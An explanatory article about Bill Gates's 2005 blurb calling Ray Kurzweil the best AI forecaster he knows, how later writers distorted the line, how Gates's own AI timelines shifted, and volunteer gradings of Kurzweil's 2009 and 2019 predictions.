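# Bill Gates's endorsement of Ray Kurzweil as "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence"

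## What did Gates write, and how has the line been repeated?

In September 2005, Viking published *The Singularity Is Near* by the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. On its jacket, Bill Gates, co-founder and then chairman of Microsoft, called Kurzweil "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". Journalists and publishers have introduced Kurzweil with that line ever since. Admirers quote it as a reason to believe his forecasts, including several on subjects other than artificial intelligence.

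Kurzweil, born in 1948, made his name with machines that recognise patterns, including a reading machine for the blind, and a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano. He took up forecasting because an inventor has to know what technology will be on the market by the time a product is ready, according to Kushner's Rolling Stone article *When Humans & Machines Merge* (2009). From his charts of computing power, Kurzweil drew what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology gets exponentially cheaper. According to Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005, after inflation, which is between thirteen and fourteen doublings. He dates his predictions by extending such curves into the future.

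People often confuse two of those dates. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. He would test for it with a strict form of the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In later interviews he calls this level artificial general intelligence (AGI). In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, from 2025, he defines it as a single system's ability to match the experts in all fields at once.

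The year 2045 belongs to a separate forecast, the Singularity, which is Kurzweil's name for the merging of human and machine intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), quotes him as saying that people will by then "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". This forecast depends on far more than AI, since Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to extend the brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". Somebody could accept the 2029 date and still find that fanciful. Kurzweil also separated the steps in the questions and answers released with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, where he wrote that machines would match human intelligence within a quarter century, and only then far surpass it and merge with people.

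### The jacket of 2005

Gates's line comes from a blurb for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (Viking, 2005). Blurbs are short endorsements, usually requested by the author or publisher. The book's official website lists five of them as "Jacket Quotes", with Gates's at the top. In the first of its two sentences, Gates called Kurzweil "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". In the second, he called the book intriguing and said it "envisions" a future in which information technologies have advanced so far and so fast that people can escape their biological limits, and life changes in ways nobody can yet imagine. He did not say whether he expected that future himself.

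On the evidence so far, the sentence is jacket copy, as no speech, article or interview has been found in which Gates used it independently of the jacket. Later writers tend to introduce it with "Gates has called him" or "Gates once said", which makes it sound like a remark he made in conversation.

A version of Gates's blurb that circulated before publication lacks "the best person I know". On 30 August 2005, about three weeks before the book came out, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit, offered advance signed copies to anyone who gave it $200. The mailing, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, by the institute's executive director (Emerson, 2005), includes only Gates's sentence about the book's vision. That sentence begins "Ray Kurzweil's intriguing new book", while the jacket has "His intriguing new book". Perhaps Gates or Viking added the compliment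 late and changed the name to a pronoun to fit, and Emerson was working from an older text. Or somebody cut the compliment for the mailing and put the name back in. The first seems more likely, since a fundraiser has little reason to remove the most flattering sentence from his most famous endorser, but nobody involved has explained the difference.

Gates had also contributed to the book he praised. Kurzweil wrote parts of it as conversations among real and imaginary people, and Gates is one of the speakers. In the acknowledgments of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) thanks Gates, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for permission to include their dialogues and for ideas that went into them. Minsky, who had mentored Kurzweil at MIT, also wrote a blurb for the jacket, as did the inventor Dean Kamen, whom Kurzweil thanks for reviewing the scientific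 content. So three of the five people who praised the book on its jacket had contributed to it in some way. Gates was therefore writing as a friendly participant, which is ordinary in publishing and doesn't make his praise insincere.

### What the sentence commits Gates to

Gates's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He ranked Kurzweil first among the people he knew. That is serious praise, since Gates knew a great many people in computing, but it doesn't tell us how good any of them were at forecasting, and Kurzweil could be the best of them and still be wrong a good deal of the time.

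Gates also limited the compliment to artificial intelligence, though Kurzweil's book has chapters and sections on genetics, nanotechnology, reversing ageing, and why humanity is probably alone in the universe. Neither sentence of the blurb contains a date, so it does not specifically endorse Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 or 2045.

Gates made the remark in 2005, when Kurzweil's best-known success was in chess. In the 1980s Kurzweil had predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The predictions he had published in 1999 for the year 2009 had not yet come due, so Gates cannot have been praising how they turned out.

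Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a Turing Award winner, went further than Gates on the same jacket by endorsing the forecast itself and, loosely, its timing. He credited Kurzweil with "a compelling case" that a civilization with superhuman capabilities is closer than most people realize.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, recommended the book while disagreeing with it. He counted himself among those "whose views differ from Ray's on the balance of promise and peril" and welcomed the book as a call for continuing dialogue about the dangers. Joy's worries went back to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil. Kushner quotes him as taken aback to hear, from someone he respected, a strong argument that sentient robots "were a near possibility". In 2000, Joy published an essay in Wired magazine about the technologies running out of control. He disagreed with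 Kurzweil's optimism much more than with his timetable. Viking still printed Joy's name on the jacket, so the other people named there did not necessarily share Kurzweil's views.

Gates had endorsed Kurzweil before, in milder terms. He wrote a blurb for *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which set out Kurzweil's forecasts for the new century, and Penguin Random House still displays it. Gates called the book's analysis "thought-provoking" and wrote that it offers a "unique look at a future" in which the abilities of computers and people "grow ever closer". Again he described a vision without vouching for it, and he did not comment on Kurzweil's skill as a forecaster until the 2005 book.

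In *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a Fortune profile, O'Keefe (2007) reported that Gates had twice invited Kurzweil to dinner at his house to pick his brain about the future of technology. O'Keefe also quotes Gates calling him a "visionary thinker and futurist". The article gives no dates for the dinners, so they may have come before or after the blurb. They are good evidence that Gates found Kurzweil worth listening to and that his interest went beyond lending his name to a book jacket, but they reveal little about which forecasts he accepted. Gates could have found Kurzweil's ideas stimulating and called him a visionary while doubting his predictions.

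### How others have used it

The book's publisher, Viking, was the first to shorten Gates's blurb. Its press release prints the sentence about predicting AI but omits the one about the book's vision. Viking also credits Kurzweil there with "a twenty-year track record of accurate predictions". In that setting, a compliment about AI forecasting becomes support for the book's whole argument, including the Singularity. The full blurb remained in print, and both sentences appear in *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* on the official website and in the paperback text in the bookseller Fishpond's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*. But other people picked up the short version.

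Some repetitions of the line omit the words "I know". An undated BioNews review of the British edition of *The Singularity Is Near* opens by quoting Gates as calling Kurzweil "the best person at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". The omission changes the claim from a comparison with people Gates knows to a comparison with everyone. The reviewer uses the quotation to introduce the book's predictions in general, and the review covers predictions ranging from nanobots in the bloodstream to the Singularity in 2045. But the reviewer ends by advising readers to treat the book as an anvil on which to hammer out ideas, rather than as certain fact.

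Becker, a severe critic of Kurzweil, made the same change when he paraphrased the line twenty years after the jacket, writing that Gates "once said that nobody was better". He lists this with the chess prediction and Kurzweil's own estimate that 86 percent of his predictions were accurate as possible reasons why Kurzweil is so sure of himself. Becker then spends much of the chapter attacking the Singularity. His overstatement of the compliment suggests that people can make this slip without a motive, because "the best person I know" is easy to remember as "the best".

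In 2009 Kushner quoted Gates's words exactly but presented them as praise for Kurzweil's wider vision. After describing Kurzweil's prediction that people and machines will merge by 2045, and the "scientific firestorm" it had caused, he wrote that Gates, "no less a pragmatist", "has hailed Kurzweil's vision", and gave the jacket sentence as proof. For the opposing view he turned to Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who called the Singularity "a new religion" and a kooky one. Gates and Lanier may have disagreed about the Singularity, as this contrast implies, but the quotation cannot establish it. Gates praised Kurzweil's forecasts of AI, and said about the wider vision only that the book contains one.

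The line circulated again in 2024, because Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and because chatbots had made his 2029 date look much less eccentric. Reports now tended to leave out the age of the remark. *Google's AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction* (Cuthbertson, 2024), published in The Independent on 13 March, uses the present tense in a subheading, where "Bill Gates calls" Kurzweil the best person he knows at predicting AI. Anyone reading that in 2024 would suppose that Gates was vouching for Kurzweil in light of ChatGPT.

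The article reports forecasts that Kurzweil had just repeated on Joe Rogan's podcast. He said that by 2029 AI would match any person and medicine would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which a year of scientific progress gives back a full year of life. The article opens with the ageing claim, though Gates's sentence is only about predicting AI. Cuthbertson also lists Gates among technologists who have praised Kurzweil "for the accuracy of his predictions", but Gates was giving his opinion of Kurzweil as a forecaster, not assessing whether his predictions had come true. The headline is also misleading, because Kurzweil had not moved the Singularity forward from 2045.

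TIME's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in the magazine's 2024 list of influential people in AI, was more careful. It introduces the line with Gates "has called him", which is accurate however old the remark is, though most readers will not guess that it was nineteen years old. The entry uses the line to support the 2029 forecast, which is at least about AI. It also mentions Kurzweil's incorrect prediction that dictation to computers would dominate writing by 2009.

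Publicity for the sequel reused Gates's old sentence. Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity is Nearer*, on the company's British site, puts it first, ahead of endorsements from the historian Yuval Noah Harari and from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose endorsement names the new book. The sequel's official website, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, also prints Gates's sentence, undated, among endorsements that other people wrote for the sequel. Gates wrote about Kurzweil and not about a particular book, which is presumably how the publisher would defend the practice. But a reader who finds the sentence among praise for the sequel will think that Gates has read the book and approves of it.

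The same company's American list, also headed *Praise for The Singularity is Nearer*, is much longer, with names from Harari to the actress Suzanne Somers, but it does not include Gates. It puts older compliments under a separate heading, "Praise for Ray Kurzweil", where Gates's would have fitted. He is also absent from Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, the American list for the 2005 book, although Kamen, Reddy and Joy are still there. The line may have moved into the publisher's description of the book, which in Goodreads' *The Singularity is Near* introduces Kurzweil as the author of the sequel, "who Bill Gates calls" the best person he knows at predicting AI.

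Penguin's text for the British paperback of *The Singularity is Nearer* shortens the wording to "the future of AI". This is the most harmless of the alterations, since it keeps "I know" and doesn't change the meaning, and the full sentence appears lower down. In the surrounding text, however, Penguin promises that "within our lifetimes" people will connect their brains directly to AI, so the compliment is again used to promote the Singularity. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about AI, used the same short form on the legal site JD Supra (2024) and stated the conclusion that publishers leave to the reader: "That means we all damn well better read his new book of predictions." He then gave Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the Singularity, using Gates's authority to support both.

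The loosest and most recent use of the line comes from Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the X Prize and later set up Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis is a longtime believer, and when O'Keefe met him in 2007 he was taking about thirty supplement pills a day on Kurzweil's dietary guidelines. In an early 2026 Metatrends newsletter, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, he writes that Gates called Kurzweil "the best at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". This time the quotation omits "person I know" but keeps the quotation marks.

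Diamandis follows the quotation with a list of Kurzweil's successful predictions, including the collapse of the Soviet Union, smartphones and the growth of the internet. He then says Kurzweil expects AGI within three years, followed by longevity escape velocity and then high-bandwidth links between brains and computers. "I believe him," he adds. The newsletter also advertises Diamandis's forthcoming book, offering readers who bought a hundred copies a ticket to a five-hour conversation with Kurzweil at MIT on 4 May 2026. The topics included whether people can reach longevity escape velocity before 2030.

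## Did Gates share Kurzweil's timeline?

For most of the time since he wrote the endorsement, Gates doesn't seem to have found Kurzweil's date of 2029 believable, although people who quote him in support of it imply that he did. He has seldom named a year for machines that match people, but his comments since 2001 show roughly what he expected. Until 2023 he usually expected them later than Kurzweil did, once by more than sixty years. He has since moved most of the way towards Kurzweil's date, and he attributes the change to software he saw for himself.

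### Before the blurb

In August 2001 Gates gave the keynote speech at an international AI conference in Seattle. According to a newspaper account that Molloy (2001) copied to a mailing list in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, Gates predicted that at least a generation would pass before computers could fool people into thinking they were human. That is close to Kurzweil's own Turing-test standard, so the two forecasts can fairly be compared. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, Gates's earliest date fell between 2026 and 2031, a range that includes Kurzweil's 2029. But Gates gave only a minimum. He also thought the difficulty lay in the software, since computers were already getting fast enough, whereas Kurzweil's best-known charts show computing power.

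Gates wasn't pessimistic about AI in general. KurzweilAI's *Gates: AI for the billions* (2001) reports that most of Microsoft's research was on AI projects, because the company believed "that these things will become real". In the same session, he conceded that Clippy, Microsoft's animated paperclip assistant, was "too obnoxious", but predicted that in about five years such humanlike interfaces would have a "rich-enough model" behind them for people to use them in front of the television. No such interface had reached living rooms by 2006, so Gates could also predict advances too early.

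A year later he sounded much more doubtful about human-level AI. The Kurzweil Library's *Gates says smart computers far off* (2002), an item on Kurzweil's own news site, summarises a report in Canada's Globe and Mail. It reports that Gates did not expect to live to see computers think and act like people, because the brain is too complex to compare with a chip's circuitry. The item contrasts this with Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would roughly match the brain's computing ability in 2019. The two claims don't strictly conflict, since a machine could have the brain's computing ability and still be unable to think.

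This conflicts with Kurzweil's date of 2029. Gates was 46 in August 2002 and would be 73 for most of 2029, while an American man of his age could expect to live into his late seventies. Unless he expected to die unusually early, he was placing human-level AI some years after Kurzweil's date. The evidence is a summary of a newspaper's summary, so his exact words are uncertain, but the general meaning is clear.

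Around 2004, shortly before the blurb, Gates said "I am an AI optimist" in Scientific American's *Talking to Bill Gates*, but he gave no timeline. He was pleased with progress in vision, speech and game-playing. But he said that researchers had managed all this "without a general theory of learning", and that work on "true learning" was still in its early stages.

### The conversation in Kurzweil's book

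The best evidence that Gates agreed with Kurzweil is a conversation that Kurzweil printed in chapter 7 of the book Gates was praising (Viking, 2005). Gates begins by saying "I agree with you 99 percent." He likes the ideas because they "are grounded in science", but he tells Kurzweil that "your optimism is almost a religious faith".

Kurzweil accepts the comparison and says people need a new religion. He and Gates agree on two principles for it, respect for consciousness and the importance of knowledge. Gates thinks it needs a charismatic leader or, failing that, a charismatic computer. Kurzweil suggests a charismatic operating system, and Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, replies that "we've already got that".

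Gates and Kurzweil disagree about machine consciousness. Gates first doubts that an artificial intelligence would be conscious "in the human sense", then says it would have a different type of consciousness, because a million computers can merge instantly into one and people cannot. Kurzweil wonders whether this is the 1 percent on which they disagree. He argues that machines could merge and stay individuals if they wanted to.

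Neither man mentions a date in the conversation. The passage just before it is about whether people who merge with their technology are still human, and Gates's 99 percent agreement presumably covers that and the book's general direction. Soon after the conversation ends, Kurzweil writes that the reverse engineering of the brain will be complete by the late 2020s, but Gates is no longer there to respond.

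Kurzweil doesn't say when or where they talked, and the jokes are so neat that somebody probably edited the text. But Gates gave permission to print it, so he was presumably content with how he came across. He was willing to appear in public as someone who expected AI to surpass biological intelligence, which goes further than the blurb but doesn't show when he expected this to happen.

### "At least five times as long"

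Gates said on Australian television on 28 May 2013 that it would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". He was answering Jessica Lee, who asked during a question-and-answer programme with a studio audience whether AI would ever surpass the human mind and how humanity would handle it. Gates also said that being surpassed would be humbling, that it would be a "looong time" before machines matched human judgement across many areas, and that the world would have to deal with climate change first. The broadcaster's page, *An Audience With Bill Gates*, lists Lee's question but not his answer, which comes from *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, a catalogue compiled by the AI research firm Emerj.

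In 2013, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 16 years away. Gates said "at least" five times as long, which would mean 2093 or later. If he had the Singularity of 2045 in mind, it would mean 2173 or later. He was joking to a studio audience and had surely not worked out either year. But the joke depends on the idea that Kurzweil is far too optimistic, which agrees with what Gates reportedly said in 2002.

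By early 2015 Gates was taking the subject more seriously. In *Bill Gates on Mobile Banking, Connecting the World and AI*, the journalist Levy (2015) asked him whether AI threatened society. Gates said that job losses would not be dramatic within ten years but could be in 20 to 30, that is, between 2035 and 2045. He called AI with goals of its own a "longer-term problem". A week later, in a Reddit question session, he again said superintelligence was decades away. These answers still place the event after 2029, though probably well before 2093.

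Gates also told Levy that he was more in the "Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in the Google camp. Kurzweil had worked at Google since 2012, so Gates was siding against him about the danger and with Joy, who had dissented on the jacket of Kurzweil's 2005 book. At a forum in China that March, according to Emerj, Gates said that machines would be superhuman "almost as soon as" somebody put the brain's learning algorithm into silicon. He expected that last step to be very quick but a long way off.

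### What changed his mind

Gates's own test for progress was reading comprehension. In 2017 a Reddit user asked him which advance he most wanted to see in his lifetime. The World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017) reports that he named the day when computers can "read and understand information like humans do".

Five years later, Gates watched a machine do something very similar. He had challenged OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to build a model that could get a top score on a high-school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI "finished it in just a few months", he wrote in a passage quoted in The Nightly's *Bill Gates*. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, he called the demonstration one of only two in his life that had struck him as revolutionary, along with that of the graphical user interface in 1980.

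Gates did not adopt Kurzweil's date of 2029. *Bill Gates predicts A.I. will change the world more and faster* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Gates wrote in his essay that AGI could be a decade or a century away, which from 2023 gives a range of 2033 to 2123. Kurzweil's date is four years before the start of that range, while 2093, the date in the television joke, falls within it. Gates was more confident about the near future, and expected weaknesses such as poor abstract reasoning to be "largely fixed in less than two years".

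In 2024 Gates no longer mentioned a century when he told the hosts of a podcast that AI "will reach superhuman levels", adding "We're not there today". The transcript is titled *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, but Gates gave no date in it. He thought the main obstacle was what he called metacognition, the ability to step back from a problem, plan an approach and check the answer. The models of the time produced one word fragment after another, so on a hard Sudoku they would commit to the first square before working out the rest. He expected some progress on this within a year and a full solution only "some time after that".

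In 2025 Gates began to give a maximum time for human-level AI to arrive, whereas in 2001 and 2013 he had given a minimum. He said in a conversation reported in TweakTown's *Bill Gates weighs in on the AI Revolution* that AI "arbitrarily smarter than humans" was "only a matter of years away". The Nightly reports his prediction that within ten years, by about 2035, people will not be needed "for most things". This differs somewhat from Kurzweil's forecast, since it is about what the economy needs as well as what machines can do. If the two forecasts are treated as roughly comparable, Gates's timeline had gone from 64 years behind Kurzweil's to about six.

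He was still cautious about particular abilities. In August 2025 he said that AI could not yet do the most complex programming, and that experts disagreed about whether this was a year or two away or more like ten (Coacci, 2025, *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises'*). A year later he had looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. He told The New York Times that such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at programming, the subject he knows best, and that Claude Code was the third technology ever to have stunned him. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the interview as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

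Gates also became less sure that the dangers were distant. He told GeekWire in August 2026 that he used to think of losing control of AI as a worry for "many years from now", but was no longer convinced. His essay of the same week, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, calls for governments to start planning immediately. In an abridged version, *Guest essay*, he writes that AI models will "soon" be substantially better than people at many tasks, and that robots will begin to compete with people at some physical jobs by the end of the decade. "Many tasks" is less than the full range that Kurzweil's forecast requires, and Gates has not endorsed the 2029 date. In his January letter, reprinted in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), he complained about people who predict that AGI will come soon, because when they miss their deadlines, the public concludes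 that it will never happen. He himself was sure that progress would not level off before passing human abilities.

Gates doesn't mention Kurzweil when he explains why he changed his mind. He talks about the biology exam, GPT-4 and Claude Code. On the podcast he said that a few people at OpenAI had sensed that larger models would cross a threshold, and added, "I didn't predict that and very few people did". He didn't say whether Kurzweil was one of the few. In 2026 he told The New York Times that recent progress had far surpassed his expectations. This suggests he hadn't believed in 2029 all along, since someone who had would have found the progress roughly on schedule.

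### Praising the forecaster and doubting the date

In 2005 Gates called Kurzweil the best predictor of AI he knew, but both before and after that he indicated that Kurzweil's most important AI prediction, human-level AI by 2029, was decades too early. This can look like a contradiction, because that prediction was central to the book and Gates was praising Kurzweil's predictions about AI in particular. Gates's "AI optimist" remark and the 99 percent would fit his having come round to Kurzweil's view by 2005, but he would then have had to change his mind again by 2013, which is a lot to assume to explain one sentence on a book jacket.

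A simpler explanation is that Gates meant the praise but doubted the date. If he expected human-level AI in about 2060, he would have thought Kurzweil's date about thirty years too early, but he would have thought anyone who believed machines could never match people was making a more basic mistake. But he would then have considered a researcher who predicted 2050 more accurate than Kurzweil, and he very probably knew some with similar views, since he had a large research laboratory full of AI specialists.

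So Kurzweil's date alone can't be why Gates ranked him first. Forecasting AI also means judging which abilities will come, in what order, and which will be good enough to sell in five or ten years. Those judgments were more useful to Gates in 2005, when Microsoft was spending heavily on speech, handwriting and vision, than a date a quarter of a century away. Even when he joked about Kurzweil's estimate in 2013, he multiplied it rather than discarding it, as one might with a forecaster who is worth listening to but always expects things too early.

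On this reading, Gates was sincere and consistent, but his endorsement can't be cited as support for Kurzweil's 2029 date. His more recent views don't change what he meant in 2005. In 2023, after GPT-4 had astonished him, he still allowed that AGI might take another hundred years.

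## How accurate were Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019?

Kurzweil judged 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 correct or nearly correct. Two groups of volunteers graded the same predictions and put the figure at 42 percent and 30 percent. A third group graded his predictions for 2019 and put it at 24 percent. All of these predictions come from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and came due after Gates wrote his blurb. They are therefore a better test of Gates's praise than the successes Gates already knew about.

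### Kurzweil's own marking

The 86 percent figure comes from Kurzweil (2010), *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He listed 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86 percent of the total. Counting only the entirely correct predictions gives 78 percent.

Kurzweil mostly uses "essentially correct" to mean late by a year or two. He had predicted that supercomputers would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate of the brain's capacity, by 2009. That year IBM's Roadrunner performed a little over one quadrillion, and IBM was planning a machine that would reach 20 in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil answered that he had dated his predictions by decade, and that his opponents usually think he is off by decades or centuries.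 He wrote that, by the same standard, his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 would be essentially correct if one passed in 2033.

That is fair if the argument is about whether something will happen at all, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know when. Not all 12 are simply late, either. Kurzweil predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, counting the chips in appliances. The estimate he cites is about 30 per home, and he gets nearer to a hundred by adding the ones in the car. He also predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, but the in-service drone he cites as evidence has a wingspan of four and a half feet.

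Many of the 115 predictions Kurzweil marked correct were clearly right. By 2009 laptops were outselling desktops, phones were mostly wireless, and people downloaded music and books without buying a physical object. Whether others were right depends heavily on how strictly they are read. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing music players clipped to blouses, computers in hearing aids, and jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. A lenient reader would agree because people now carried computers on their bodies all day, which was the gist of the prediction, but a strict reader would object that a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket and that hardly anyone wore a computer as an earring.

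Kurzweil also predicted "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" for the ten years to 2009, "despite occasional corrections". He calls this clearly correct because American output grew 21 percent after inflation over the decade and fell only in 2009. Those figures and the caveat about corrections support a lenient reading. But the decade ended in a severe recession, and someone who relied on the word "continuous" when deciding whether to buy a house in 2007 would have felt misled.

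A third prediction was that at least half of all transactions would take place online. Kurzweil marked it correct by measuring transactions by their dollar value, since traders exchange trillions of dollars' worth of currency electronically each day. Most people reading it in 1999 would probably have thought of shopping, and the prediction was false if each purchase counts once.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* mocks this kind of defence. It quotes a February 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said "By 2010 computers will disappear", meaning that they would become small enough to vanish into clothes and surroundings. It says he would want anyone who can still see a computer to know that he is "technically correct". A prediction that can be defended this way was too vague to guide anyone beforehand.

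Kurzweil complains that critics select his failed predictions. He says one critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out almost all of the other 127 he counts as right. Choosing predictions at random, or grading every one, would avoid this problem.

### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assessed both the 2009 and 2019 predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also uses Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five case studies. Armstrong began his assessment of the 2009 predictions by choosing ten at random and marking them himself in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He found five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and he couldn't classify the other one.

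Armstrong then looked for other judges, since many of the marks depend on opinion. A companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), describes the method. He split the predictions into 172 statements and advertised for volunteers on the discussion site Less Wrong and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people signed up and nine submitted judgments. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, marking them true, weakly true, weakly false, false, or impossible to decide. One volunteer marked all 172 and another only ten. The nine made 531 judgments in total, about three per statement.

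Under the instructions, volunteers were to give an ambiguous statement no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. But they could count as correct any prediction that had come true by 2011, and they were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious.

Of the nine volunteers' judgments, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works, was harsher, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false. That result deserves less weight, because the volunteers chose which statements to mark and most statements got only one opinion. Both groups' figures for true predictions were far below 86 percent. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable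 prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Lateness can't account for much of the gap, because the volunteers had already allowed two extra years. Another possible explanation is that they didn't know what technology could do. Kurzweil accuses his critics of this, and a reader made the same point in the discussion under Armstrong's results, adding that people are pessimistic to protect themselves from disappointment. There is some truth in this, since translation apps for phones, for example, had appeared only in the last months of 2009. But people who read futurology forums are more likely than most to have heard of such technology and to be sympathetic to futurists. Some judgments also depended on how a prediction was interpreted, such as whether a computer carried in a pocket counts as a computer in clothing, and technical knowledge doesn't settle that.

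Kurzweil's score also depends on how his predictions are divided. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counts that as one prediction and marks it wrong. Armstrong's method counts it as two, and one volunteer described marking the first half of such a pair false and the second half true. The split gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional. Splitting can also lower his score when several statements depend on one that turns out false.

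### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and many more judges. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned their marks and 24 completed the whole list, according to the summary on Slashdot, a technology news site. They made 3,078 judgments. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), volunteers were again to mark the statements in random order on a five-point scale and ignore triviality. There was no grace period this time, so a statement had to be true in 2019, and volunteers were to disregard any changes since then due to Covid-19.

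The results were much worse than those for 2009:

| Mark | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The judges agreed moderately well. For a typical statement, their marks were about one point from the average. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting very rapid progress in AI, so they were not all sceptics about technology.

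The rule about Covid-19 lowered Kurzweil's score. He had predicted that most teaching would be remote, which was false in 2019 but true for much of 2020. One volunteer thought this was unlucky. Another replied that Kurzweil had described normal conditions, while the lockdowns were a temporary emergency. The second view seems right, because Kurzweil had expected better technology to replace schools, but a pandemic closed them.

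Five statements were plainly false according to every judge who marked them. All five concern virtual reality or communication at a distance. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes, that people would be unable to tell whether somebody was physically present, and that convincing artificial touch would be widely available. He also predicted that people would use these technologies for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer them to the real thing even with a partner nearby. This is the clearest example of the problem of dependent statements, because without convincing artificial touch the medical and sexual uses had to fail too, and one bad guess produced several false marks. That makes 52 percent a somewhat unfair measure of how often his judgment failed, though he did choose to build so much on one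 guess.

### Did the predictions about AI do better?

Gates praised only Kurzweil's predictions about AI, so misjudging virtual reality and foreseeing the laptop are both irrelevant to whether Gates was right. In the discussion of Armstrong's first results, a reader who looked at the 2019 predictions in 2020 suggested that Kurzweil overestimates how fast hardware and biology will change and is generally much better on software. If so, the overall scores understate his skill at predicting AI.

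For 2009, Kurzweil's own marks point the other way. He marked 20 predictions partially correct or wrong, and at least nine of them concern speech, language or other intelligent software. Speech recognition did particularly badly, although he had founded a company that developed it. These ten predictions depend on it:

| Predicted for 2009 | Kurzweil's mark |
|---|---|
| People create most text by dictation | Partially correct |
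| People create most text by speaking (education) | Wrong |
| Writers use voice-activated word processing | Correct |
| Spoken-language interfaces are everywhere | Partially correct |
| Students use computers mainly by voice and a pencil-like pointer | Partially correct |
| Intelligent assistants routinely answer questions | Partially correct |
| Deaf people commonly read live transcripts of speech | Partially correct |
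| Blind people talk to their reading and navigation devices | Correct |
| Listening machines translate speech as people talk | Correct |
| People commonly use translating telephones | Essentially correct |

Kurzweil gave himself four out of ten here, compared with 86 percent on the full list. The first three rows are nearly the same prediction, taken from different parts of the book, but he marked them partially correct, wrong and correct respectively. Since he didn't mark his own predictions consistently, small differences between other people's scores don't mean much.

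Most of these failures had more to do with people's habits than with what the software could do. Kurzweil cites a New York Times report that a leading dictation program got 99.5 percent of words right. The software worked well enough, at least in good conditions, but people kept typing. This matters for judging him on AI because a forecaster could be good at predicting what machines will be able to do but poor at predicting whether people will use them.

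Some of his AI predictions for 2009 were good. He expected people to use translation software widely, and by 2010 Google was offering it free in 57 languages. He also expected pocket-sized machines that read print aloud to blind people. His own company began selling one in 2008, so this is better evidence of his skill as an inventor than of his ability to foresee other people's work. He graded his AI predictions leniently too. He marked as correct his prediction that computers would routinely have cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces, while conceding that face recognition was "not widely used yet".

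The reader's suggestion fits 2019 better. According to the same comment, speech recognition, automatic transcription and usable translation in conversation had arrived by then, though only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also correctly expected neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to be in wide use, and the reader doubted that many people would have taken this seriously in 1999. But Kurzweil had paired them with genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection and never became nearly as important, so a strict judge could still mark the sentence false.

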